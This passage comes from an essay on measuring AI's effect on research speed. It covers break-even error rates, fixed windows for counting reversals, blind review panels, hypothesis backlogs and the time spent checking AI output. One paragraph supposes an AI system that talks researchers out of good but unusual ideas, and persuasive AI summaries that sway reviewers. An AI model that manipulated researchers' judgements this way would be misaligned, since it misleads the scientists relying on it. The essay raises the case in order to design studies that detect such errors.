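Lijo proposes reporting the break-even point for such a trade, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. Here that is 8 / 0.15, or about 53 days. AI saves time overall if a wrong decision wastes less time than that. In this case a wrong decision wastes 42 to 50 days, so AI saves slightly more time than it loses. If a mistaken "pursue" tied up a team for six months, AI would lose time overall.

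Organisers need to track every decision for the same length of time, and for long enough to see reversals. If the example study ended on day 45, they would count all the faulty AI-assisted decisions, which come to light on day 42, and none of the faulty unaided ones, which come to light on day 50. They should therefore count reversals within a fixed period after each decision, such as 60 days.

A team that wrongly pursues an idea will probably notice when the experiments fail, but a team that wrongly drops one may never find out, because it has little reason to look at it again. An AI system that talked researchers out of good but unusual ideas would therefore produce fast decisions and hardly any reversals. To find such mistakes, organisers could have somebody continue work on a random sample of dropped questions, at some expense. A reversal also doesn't always mean the original decision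 was a mistake, since a result that nobody could have known about can overturn a sound decision.

A blind panel can deal with part of this. Its members see the evidence available on the day of the decision and judge whether it justified the choice, without knowing the study arm, the time taken or what happened next. They can assess dropped questions as easily as pursued ones. The panel needs several members because specialists disagree about evidence, as they do about proposals. A persuasive AI-written summary could also win them over, as it did the researcher, but this is less likely if they see the underlying results too.

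### Time saved early, spent later

AI can speed up the early stages of research and lengthen the wait for the later ones. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a September 2026 report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying AI output.

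In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog had grown. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. These are self-reports, which can be badly wrong about time, and the scientists came from online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users.

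A backlog can lengthen the time to a decision even when AI speeds up every task it is used for. Suppose a laboratory can test four hypotheses a month and its researchers think of four a month. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses to six a month, the queue grows by two a month and reaches 24 after a year. If the laboratory tests them in order, a new hypothesis then waits six months for its test. Measuring time from the start of the experiment would leave out those six months.

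The laboratory doesn't have to test ideas in order. It could drop the weakest without testing them, and a longer list may even help if researchers can tell which ideas are good. A growing backlog is therefore a reason to look at which questions are waiting, but doesn't by itself show that research has slowed.

Queues can also bias trials. If both arms share one microscope, the AI arm's extra experiments delay the control arm's experiments. The control arm then reaches decisions later than it would if nobody had AI, which makes AI look better than it is. Reserving equal microscope time for each arm prevents this.

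*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, captures some of the checking in over half a million research messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

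A follow-up rate doesn't measure time, because one follow-up may take ten seconds and another may start an afternoon's work. Checks that scientists make by reading a paper or running an experiment leave no trace in the chat. A low rate could mean that the answers were good or that the scientists trusted them too readily. 许 notes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the study, that OpenAI protected privacy by classifying the messages with software and not reading them, so nobody could check the classifications by hand.

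The study also surveyed 251 of the scientists. They estimated that work of the same quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The estimate was 2.83 times for research software and 1.35 times for administration. Yet the difficulty they named most often, at 45.4%, was the time needed to check and correct outputs. The two answers are compatible if the scientists included checking time in their estimates, but a survey can't show whether they did.

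As long as people have to read an AI's answers, checking them takes time, even if every answer is perfect. Lijo calculates that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the time experts need to review each output would limit GPT-5, a 2025 model, to a 3.6-fold speed-up however good its work was. Checking also takes longer in some fields than in others. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a predicted protein and try it in a living system, so the same time saved early on could greatly shorten the mathematician's decision and barely affect the biologist's.

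Researchers can find out where the time goes by recording the dates when the hypothesis was ready, the experiment began, the first result arrived and somebody had checked it, as well as the date of the final decision. Chan and colleagues propose time-tracking software for AI researchers that would log reviewing AI output and debugging AI behaviour as separate activities. With both kinds of record, an analyst could tell a week spent waiting for equipment from a week spent correcting the AI.
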